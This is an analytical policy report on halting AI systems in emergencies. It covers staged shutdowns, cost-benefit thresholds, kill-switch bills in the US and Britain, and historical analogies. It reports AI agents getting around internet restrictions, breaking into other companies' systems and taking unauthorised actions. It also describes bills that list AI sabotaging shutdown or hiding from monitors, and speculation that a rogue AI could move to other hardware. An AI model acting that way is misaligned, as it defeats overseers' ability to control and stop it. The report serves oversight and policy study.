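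### When stages take too long

If each stage in the example took ten minutes to carry out and check, responders would stop the customer's agent in the first cluster only at the end of the third stage, half an hour after they began. By then, an agent that doubled its number of chips every ten minutes would have grown from 2,000 chips to 16,000.

Whether a narrow first attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to work and how much damage the delay allows. Let *C* be the cost of a broad halt, *c* the cost of the narrow attempt, *p* the chance that it succeeds and *D* the extra damage if it fails. Trying the narrow stop first costs less on average when

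p × C > c + (1 − p) × D.

Suppose a broad halt costs $10 million, while a narrow one costs $500,000 and has a 60% chance of success. If a broad halt follows any failure, trying the narrow one first is the better choice as long as failure would cause less than $13.75 million of extra damage. The extra damage might easily stay below that during a slow fraud but exceed it during an attack on a power grid.

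Power grids have automatic relays that disconnect feeders in blocks when the frequency falls too far, in case events move too quickly for people to respond. In February 2021 the Texas grid spent more than four minutes below 59.4 hertz. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, many more power stations would have disconnected to prevent damage. An AI operator could set similar deadlines, so that the next stage of a halt begins automatically unless someone confirms that the last one worked. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts follows the same principle.

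Responders could also reverse the stages, stopping everything for a few minutes and then releasing each job once they have cleared it. Such a pause does little harm if the chips stay on and keep the models' weights in memory. Cutting the power would extend a ten-minute pause to hours because the weights would have to be reloaded. Disconnecting the fleet from outside networks could achieve much of the same effect, since it would stop an agent from attacking anyone while staff looked for it.

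An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that shutting down everything to stop one agent does more damage than the incident, and that organisations should instead prepare to revoke an agent's access to one system without affecting anything else. This is a good reason to begin narrowly when responders can identify the agent.

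### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed American proposal for stages is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give an emergency order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of the following would count, unless it happened in "red-teaming or other structured testing":

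- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

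Companies would have to be able to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Throttling is not on this list. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring graduated measures, which might include slowing the model's answers, giving it fewer chips, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

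Although the bill exempts no service, it would require an emergency order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The order would therefore be judged against the danger, not against the harm it could cause people who use the system. When writing the general rules, the Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill does not repeat that duty for an actual order. A hospital's dependence on a model might therefore influence the rules without anyone having to consider it when issuing an order.

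The company would have to tell users about the order as far as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The bill sets no conditions for ending an order and no sequence for restoring services.

It also applies more readily to models than to chips. It covers a company only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It probably wouldn't cover a cloud company that only rented out the accelerators, or the mid-sized firm with the rogue agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario.

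### Lieu's case for something in between

Lieu defends the bill in *AI is already too powerful* (2026), an opinion article of 14 August. He cites the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. He argues that the government had to improvise with export controls and had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

This is a largely fair description of the law, since no statute set out thresholds or steps for such an emergency. But many intermediate options were technically possible, as the government showed when it later approved Mythos 5 for selected organisations. The government had no procedure for choosing such an option first.

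The bill would supply only part of that procedure. Lieu describes its response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the text has no such rule. Proportionality might lead the Secretary to try restrictions first, but the Secretary could still order any of the compulsory actions, including an immediate shutdown. That freedom would be useful against a fast threat but risky if officials overestimated the danger.

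In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) also claimed that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June order and the Hugging Face intrusion. Neither case falls clearly under the bill. In June there was no public evidence of an event on the bill's list. The intrusion began in a structured test of a model that OpenAI had not released, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover it. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company's systems, but the bill would still apply only to systems offered to others.

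### Other American proposals

California nearly enacted a shutdown law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy or adapted version under their control. When carrying one out, a developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not require at that point. The bill left that judgement to the company and provided no intermediate steps.

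SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to be able to shut down the computing resources a customer was using to train or operate models, if the customer had enough computing power to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch for advanced systems, according to The Indian Express (2026). The order does not give anyone the power to stop a model. The newspaper notes that an abrupt shutdown could disrupt connected systems such as power grids and finance. The panel would have to address this risk if it recommended a kill switch.

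Two federal bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 24 September, according to ITPro. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company, not the government. On 16 September he sought unanimous consent to speed up his bill. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul's example raises the question of exemptions, since a switch that stopped a general model could also stop medical software built on it.

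The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would allow action before an incident happens.

Under Anthropic's proposal, an outside evaluator would report a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt a model's release, Tom's Hardware reports. The danger would have to threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. This process would protect customers from a hasty order but would be slow against an agent already attacking hospitals.

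### Proposals in Britain

In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a new clause proposed by the Labour MP, would give ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of whole data centres or of individual AI systems in them. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, summarises the test as reasonable grounds to believe that the technology has been compromised and is likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life. Ministers could therefore act before the harm occurred.

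Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government would give them as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge an order in the High Court. Before restarting, they would have to reduce the risk and begin monitoring for further incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no such conditions for restarting. The notice would help hospitals switch to a fallback but would also give the operator of a rogue model time to move it.

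Members of the House of Lords called for similar powers, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused. Its Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the country would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good reason to doubt that a British switch could stop a model worldwide, but a weaker reply to Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, who backed Sobel's amendment partly so that the government could stop attacks launched from British data centres.

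The government proposed a narrower amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Lords added a clause on AI agents, and MPs have since debated it. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information after an incident involving a "loss of oversight or control". It would improve the records responders use but provides no power to halt anything.

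According to Mondaq, the EU AI Act already lets authorities order the withdrawal of some high-risk AI systems, although it is unclear how this would work when the system runs outside the EU.

### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

The American elections in November improved the prospects for new AI legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. Lieu will then join the House leadership, but he wants a vote on his bill before the present Congress ends on 3 January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed by then.

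| Proposal | Who would decide on a stop | Stages or regard for dependent services | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Proportionate orders; throttling, backups and critical infrastructure considered in the rules | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | The company | Kennedy's public case for the bill sets out no stages | Fast-track attempt blocked on 16 September; no later vote on public record |
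| AI Emergency Button Act, House | Not specified in Kean's public announcement | Not specified there | Introduced on 24 September; no vote on public record |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Suspension or restriction of development | Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author, is revising it, and her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes |
| SB 1047, California | The developer | Critical infrastructure considered during a shutdown; no stages | Vetoed in September 2024 |
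| Newsom's order, California | Nobody yet | For the expert panel to study | Issued on 18 September; no panel recommendation on public record |
| British shutdown amendments | Ministers, under Sobel's version | One AI system or a whole data centre; notice and conditions for restarting | Rejected by the government |

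## Whether decision-makers would order a broad halt

Many of the proposals in Washington and London would let an official or a company stop an AI system. Whoever held that power would still have to decide whether a particular halt would do more good than harm. By a simple test, a halt is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C.

Here *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *L* is the loss it would cause if nobody intervened, *e* is the share of that loss the halt would prevent, and *C* is the halt's collateral cost. In the earlier formula for staged halts, *p* was the chance that a narrow stop would succeed.

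### How a narrow option changes the choice

Suppose a rogue agent could do $1,000 billion of damage. Halting the operator's whole fleet would prevent 50% of it but cost bystanders $50 billion. Halting only the cluster where the agent seems to be running would prevent 40% and cost them $1 billion. The table shows the expected net benefit (p × e × L − C) under these invented figures.

| Probability that the threat is real | Cluster halt | Fleet halt | Best choice |
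|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$0.6 billion | −$49.5 billion | No halt |
| 1% | $3 billion | −$45 billion | Cluster |
| 10% | $39 billion | $0 | Cluster |
| 30% | $119 billion | $100 billion | Cluster |
| 49% | $195 billion | $195 billion | Either |
| 70% | $279 billion | $300 billion | Fleet |

Compared with no halt, the fleet halt is worth its cost when *p* is above 10% (50 / 500), and the cluster halt when *p* is above 0.25% (1 / 400). If both are available, the fleet halt is the better choice only when *p* is above 49% (49 / 100), because it would prevent $100 billion more damage than the cluster halt but cost $49 billion more.

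An operator whose only option was to stop the whole fleet would do nothing at 1% and halt everything at 30%. If it could also stop a single cluster, it would do that in both cases. Having a narrow option therefore makes an operator more likely to halt something but less likely to order a broad halt.

The 49% threshold assumes that the operator chooses only once. Suppose instead that *e* is the chance of stopping the agent completely. Out of 100 real emergencies, a cluster halt would succeed in 40, and a fleet halt in those 40 plus ten more. If the operator halts the cluster and the attack visibly continues, the threat is certainly real and the case is one of the other 60. A fleet halt would work in ten of those, or one in six. If most of the damage is still to come, widening the halt would prevent about $167 billion in damage on average and cost another $49 billion. An operator that was right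 to start with one cluster could therefore also be right to halt the fleet an hour later.

### Deciding before the facts are clear

Early in an emergency, nobody would know *p* precisely, and a single report could change the estimate greatly. Suppose officials put *p* at 5% and then receive a report that is 20 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is a false alarm. Their estimate rises to 51%, which in the example is just enough to justify halting the fleet. If the report is equally likely either way, the estimate stays at 5%.

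Officials could wait for better evidence, but the harm might grow in the meantime. Suppose they can only halt the whole fleet, and an hour's investigation would settle whether the threat was real. A halt after that hour would prevent 30% of the loss, compared with 50% for an immediate halt. If *p* is 15%, the expected net benefit is $25 billion for halting immediately and $37.5 billion for waiting, because waiting avoids a pointless $50 billion halt in the 85% of cases where the threat is not real. Waiting is better whenever *p* is below 20%. If the agent spread so fast that the later halt would prevent only 10% of the loss, waiting would be better only if *p* were below about 11%.

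A real investigation might not give an answer in an hour. OpenAI took about a day to connect its July alert with Hugging Face.

### How officials approached the choice in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour RAND exercises that rehearsed a similar decision. The exercises began in spring 2025, and participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

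In all four exercises, participants doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected systems and asked how to shut down only the riskiest ones. They also wanted estimates of how emergency measures would affect society. In terms of the formula, they didn't know *C* and suspected that *e* was low.

The participants' preferred response depended heavily on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help. They identified some measures they would take in either case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to accept disruptive preventive measures.

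These exercises give only modest evidence of what a real government would do. Of the 50 or so participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. Nobody lost access to a real service or had to face voters afterwards. The scenario was also more about robots and infrastructure than accelerators.

### False alarms and lost trust

A rule that is right on average can still produce many false alarms. If officials halted the fleet every time *p* was exactly 10%, nine out of ten halts would be false alarms. At the cluster halt's threshold of 0.25%, 399 out of 400 would be. The halts would still break even, because the one real threat would do so much damage. But operators might begin to delay or challenge orders long before that threat arrived.

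Lost trust can be added to the formula as a cost *T* that arises only when the alarm is false:

p × e × L > C + (1 − p) × T.

If *T* is $20 billion, the threshold rises from 0.25% to 5% for the cluster halt, but only from 10% to about 13.5% for the fleet halt. Trust therefore matters most for cheap halts, which officials might otherwise order on weak evidence. Officials could reduce the damage to trust by publishing their reasons afterwards and compensating customers whose work was interrupted.

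### Deaths and very large losses

Economists often convert deaths into money to compare them with other losses. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which would make 10,000 deaths a loss of about $130 billion. Many people would reject such a calculation in an emergency, especially if the halt itself could cause deaths.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent will kill 1,000 people, and a fleet halt would prevent half of those deaths. On average, the halt would save 50 lives. If it also caused 20 deaths by interrupting hospital services, it would still prevent more deaths than it caused. But nine times out of ten, the agent would not have killed anyone, and the official who ordered the halt would have to explain the 20 deaths it caused. An official might therefore hesitate to order the halt even if the calculation was sound.

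Very large losses create the opposite problem. If *L* were $1,000 trillion, the fleet halt in the example would be worth its cost whenever *p* exceeded 0.01%. Nobody can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.001%, so almost any alarming story could justify a halt. For such threats, officials may do better to agree beforehand on what evidence would trigger a halt than to estimate *p* during the emergency.

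### Who bears the cost

The formula includes everyone's losses, but a company may consider mainly its own. Suppose an operator would bear 20% of the collateral cost, through lost revenue and refunds, but only 2% of the damage the agent does. A fleet halt would cost the operator $10 billion and prevent at most $10 billion of its own losses, so it would gain nothing even if the threat were certain. A cluster halt would cost it $200 million and be worthwhile for it if the probability of the threat were above 2.5%, which is ten times the threshold for society as a whole.

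Making companies liable for more of the damage would bring their choice closer to the one society would make. An official has different incentives, since other people bear the lost business but the official may be blamed for it. Voters can see which services stopped, but they may never know whether the order prevented a disaster.

### The European airspace closure of 2010

On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash towards Europe. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. Ash had shut down all four engines of a British Airways aircraft in 1982 and a KLM aircraft in 1989, although both crews restarted engines and landed safely. The international guidance for pilots was to avoid ash altogether, and it set no safe concentration.

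From 15 April, most countries in northern and central Europe closed their airspace. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights over about a week, affecting some ten million passengers, according to the air-traffic organisation Eurocontrol. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, estimated that they lost $1.7 billion in revenue in the first six days. Airlines also had to pay for many stranded passengers' hotels and meals, even though it was governments that had closed the airspace.

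The guidance treated any visible or forecast ash as unsafe, so officials did not need to estimate the probability of a crash. As the closure continued, airlines flew test aircraft, reported no damage and complained that authorities were relying too heavily on computer forecasts. Engine makers then agreed that their engines could tolerate some ash. On 20 April Britain's Civil Aviation Authority allowed flights where the ash concentration was at most 2 milligrams per cubic metre.

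By 18 May Britain had graded limits on flying through ash. Aircraft could fly normally below 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre and with extra precautions up to 2. Between 2 and 4 they could fly for a limited time if the manufacturer agreed, and above 4 they could not fly. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, airlines cancelled only about 900 of some 90,000 flights over three days. The new limits probably helped, but the ash was also coarser and fell to the ground sooner.

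The first closure may still have been the right decision. Gislason and colleagues (2011) found that the ash was unusually sharp and abrasive, which supported the authorities' concern. No airliner crashed, but this doesn't show that the closure was necessary, since there might have been no crashes without it.

These events suggest that officials will order a very broad stop if an existing rule requires it and failure could kill hundreds of people at once. They also suggest that a broad stop soon creates pressure for a narrower one. But the comparison with AI fails in several ways, partly because scientists can measure ash and it does not hide or copy itself. Grounding every aircraft also removes nearly all the danger to passengers, so *e* is close to 1, whereas an accelerator halt could leave copies of the agent running elsewhere.

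### California's power cuts of 2019

Californian utilities sometimes switch off power lines in dry, windy weather so that a broken wire cannot start a fire. In October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) did this on a much larger scale than before. Beginning on 9 October, it cut power to more than 700,000 customer accounts serving about two million people. Later that month it cut off more than 900,000. Michael Wara, an energy-policy researcher at Stanford University, estimated that the first cut could cost the economy up to $2.5 billion.

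PG&E had good reason to fear another fire. In November 2018, one of its lines had started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and caused losses that the insurer Munich Re put at $16.5 billion. If the October power cut cost $2.5 billion and was certain to prevent a fire of that size, it was worthwhile if the probability of such a fire without the cut was above about 15%, leaving aside the value of the lives.

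PG&E's own threshold was much lower. A California utility can be liable for fire damage from its equipment even if it was not negligent, and fire claims had driven PG&E into bankruptcy protection in January 2019. It paid customers only about $86 million in credits for the first October cut. If those credits were its only cost, and it would have had to pay for the whole fire, its threshold was about 0.5%. The AI operator in the earlier example is in the opposite position, because it would bear a larger share of the losses from the halt than of those from the threat.

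After the first October cut, inspectors found more than 100 places where wind had damaged equipment. Some of that damage might have started fires if the lines had been live, but no one can know how many. The cuts did not prevent every fire. On 23 October the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings, began at a high-voltage line that PG&E had left on while switching off lower-voltage lines nearby.

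California's utility regulator later penalised PG&E $106 million for its handling of that autumn's cuts. PG&E had failed to warn about 50,000 customers, including about 1,100 who depended on electricity for medical reasons, and its website had failed when people needed it. The company then installed more switches so that it could cut off smaller areas. The number of customers affected, counted once for each cut, fell from about two million in 2019 to about 650,000 in 2020 and 80,000 in 2021. Milder weather accounted for some of this improvement.

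The most useful lesson for an AI halt is that PG&E repeatedly took a costly precaution, cutting power, when it would have to pay for the disaster. However, forecasters could see dangerous winds coming days ahead, and PG&E could estimate the risk from years of fire records. An AI emergency might come with no warning and no close precedent. Unlike wind, an AI might also respond to a shutdown by moving to another operator's hardware.

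### What AI companies stopped between July and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to stop some of its work during the summer, but neither announced a halt to its public services. They mainly restricted training, testing and new products.

| When | What the company stopped | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research clusters, where a run could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI said that its products stayed available |
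| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold | Existing products continued |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Training of unreleased models in some environments, for several weeks | Delayed new features; no public report of lost service |
| OpenAI, late September to 1 October | All training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | No public report of lost service |
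| OpenAI, late September | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers did not receive the new model |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the August pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI let some research restart under new controls and gave safety work priority in moving to the more secure systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work, most deployment and most research continued. According to Gulf News, OpenAI also said that the July intrusion had not affected its customers' data or the availability of its products.

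OpenAI's response spared customers, but the company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing for its investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of the inference it covers. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

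In mid-August, Anthropic had taken a different public position, saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training after the incidents it had reported on 30 July and an unauthorised action by Mythos 5 in a British government test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents and the unauthorised action.

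Anthropic used the pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its testing environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), so the pause also affected customers, who had to wait longer for those features.

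OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

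The same incident shows that even a narrow stop that disrupts little can come late. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for resolving its most serious alerts, though it is unclear whether this was one of them. The delay came from confusion over procedure rather than concern for customers, since stopping one training run would not have interrupted any of them.

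OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Cancelling a release may be expensive for the company, but no hospital or bank depends on a model that has never been on sale. These decisions therefore don't show whether either company would stop a service its customers were using. Anthropic did so in June when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only under a government order.

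### Anthropic's further pause in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another slowdown. The company paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, but kept its existing models available. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei acknowledged "costly delays".

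No known incident prompted this decision. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted more time to improve its safeguards and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter period to investor pressure to release models quickly.

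Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it had paused a model release, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had been public for less than two weeks, and a share price can move for many reasons on any one day. Investors may also accept a delay to future products more readily than a halt that stops current revenue.

### Those who fear a halt ordered too readily

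Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could itself cause economic harm if someone used it "too aggressively or without clear standards". In terms of the formula, he is warning that officials might overestimate *p* or overlook part of *C*. He does not oppose every switch, however, and thinks that clear rules could encourage businesses to adopt AI, because uncertainty often discourages them more than regulation does.

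The Indian Express also reports the fear, which NVIDIA shares, that hackers might take control of the switch. The formula has no term for that risk. A switch that attackers could use creates expected harm every day, even if officials never order a halt, so its owner would have to count that harm when deciding whether to install it.

Others object mainly to losing ground to rivals. Condon reports that President Donald Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", arguing that others wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead of China. Amodei favours slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. In the essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to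 believe it could not build AI safely.

This concern is a stronger objection to a long halt of research than to a short halt of dangerous chips. A two-day halt would delay a developer's progress by two days. But if officials had no agreed conditions for ending it, the developer would have to allow for the possibility that it might last two months.

### Those who fear that nobody would order one

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that competition gives every developer an incentive "to work at breakneck speed". A company that slows down alone weakens its position, he told The Verge, according to eWeek. The same pressure would discourage a company from halting alone. If it halted because it suspected its own model while competitors kept serving customers, it might lose customers for good even if the alarm proved false.

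The pauses in 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this view, since both companies voluntarily gave up some progress. But they acted mostly after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI.

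Rep. Ted Lieu wants an emergency power for a related reason. In a CNBC interview republished by his office, he urged Congress to act during 2026 because advanced models were already hacking companies. A government order covering every competitor would remove much of the commercial penalty for stopping. It could also make an official's mistake much more harmful, because customers would have fewer companies to turn to.

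The two fears are about different mistakes, and one rule can reduce both. An operator could stop a single research job automatically after a serious alert, since a false alarm would do little harm. It could require stronger evidence and approval from several people before halting the fleet, and set a deadline for that decision so that disagreement did not become a refusal by default.

### What remains if nobody halts the chips in time

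A fleet halt looks less drastic compared with the measures that might remain if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer examined three such measures that the United States might be able to start quickly and alone, and concluded that none was likely to be a reliable solution.

The first is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, perhaps by a factor of ten if they had metal siding and no windows. The AI might therefore survive in data centres while people lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

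Shutting down the global internet could disrupt finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure, though it would not involve nuclear weapons. It would also be hard to complete, because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links and satellites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

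Vermeer considers specialised AI tools relatively promising but highly speculative. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would find and delete it. Both would have to spread through other people's computers, and the second might need so much independence that its makers lost control of it too.

In the formula, *C* is very large for these measures and *e* is low or unknown. If a global shutdown cost $10 trillion and prevented 20% of the loss, even a threat that was certain would have to cause more than $50 trillion in losses to justify it. Vermeer considers these measures only for an AI that threatens the survival of the government or humanity. Where responders can identify particular data centres, he thinks cutting their power would probably do less harm.

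This gives officials a reason to act while the agent is still confined to a few sites. If they would otherwise expect to order a global shutdown, halting the fleet early would also avoid the harm from that shutdown. But the argument depends on evidence that the agent is likely to spread, because without that evidence officials could justify any halt by comparing it with the worst measure they can imagine.

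### Growing dependence

As more people rely on AI, a broad halt costs more. If the example's collateral cost of $50 billion grew by 30% a year, it would reach about $186 billion after five years. The fleet halt would then be worth ordering only when *p* was above 37%, compared with 10% at the start. An official who was 20% sure of a threat would order the halt today but not in five years. By then, many organisations might have lost the staff and skills they needed to work without AI.

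The threat may grow too, because an agent that can reach more businesses and machines can do more damage. If *L* also rose by 30% a year, the threshold would stay at 10%. Dependence therefore makes a halt harder to justify only if the collateral cost grows faster than the loss the halt can prevent. One reason to expect this is that AI is already on phones, laptops and physical networks as well as in data centres, as Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro. As AI spreads further, halting one company's accelerators may prevent a smaller share of the damage, which lowers *e*.

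Drills and fallbacks can reduce the collateral cost. If that cost grows 30% a year, they would have to remove about 23% of it each year to keep it level (1 − 1 / 1.3). If they halved the $186 billion, the threshold would fall from 37% to about 19%. Drills could also increase *e* by showing which switches failed to stop their targets.

A fallback helps in a broad halt only if it would keep working during the halt. A bank that has a second AI company as a backup would therefore also need staff or ordinary software to do its most urgent work, and it would have to pay for them even in years without an emergency. Companies have little reason to pay for this if they think nobody will ever order a broad halt, and if they don't prepare, officials will find a halt harder to order.
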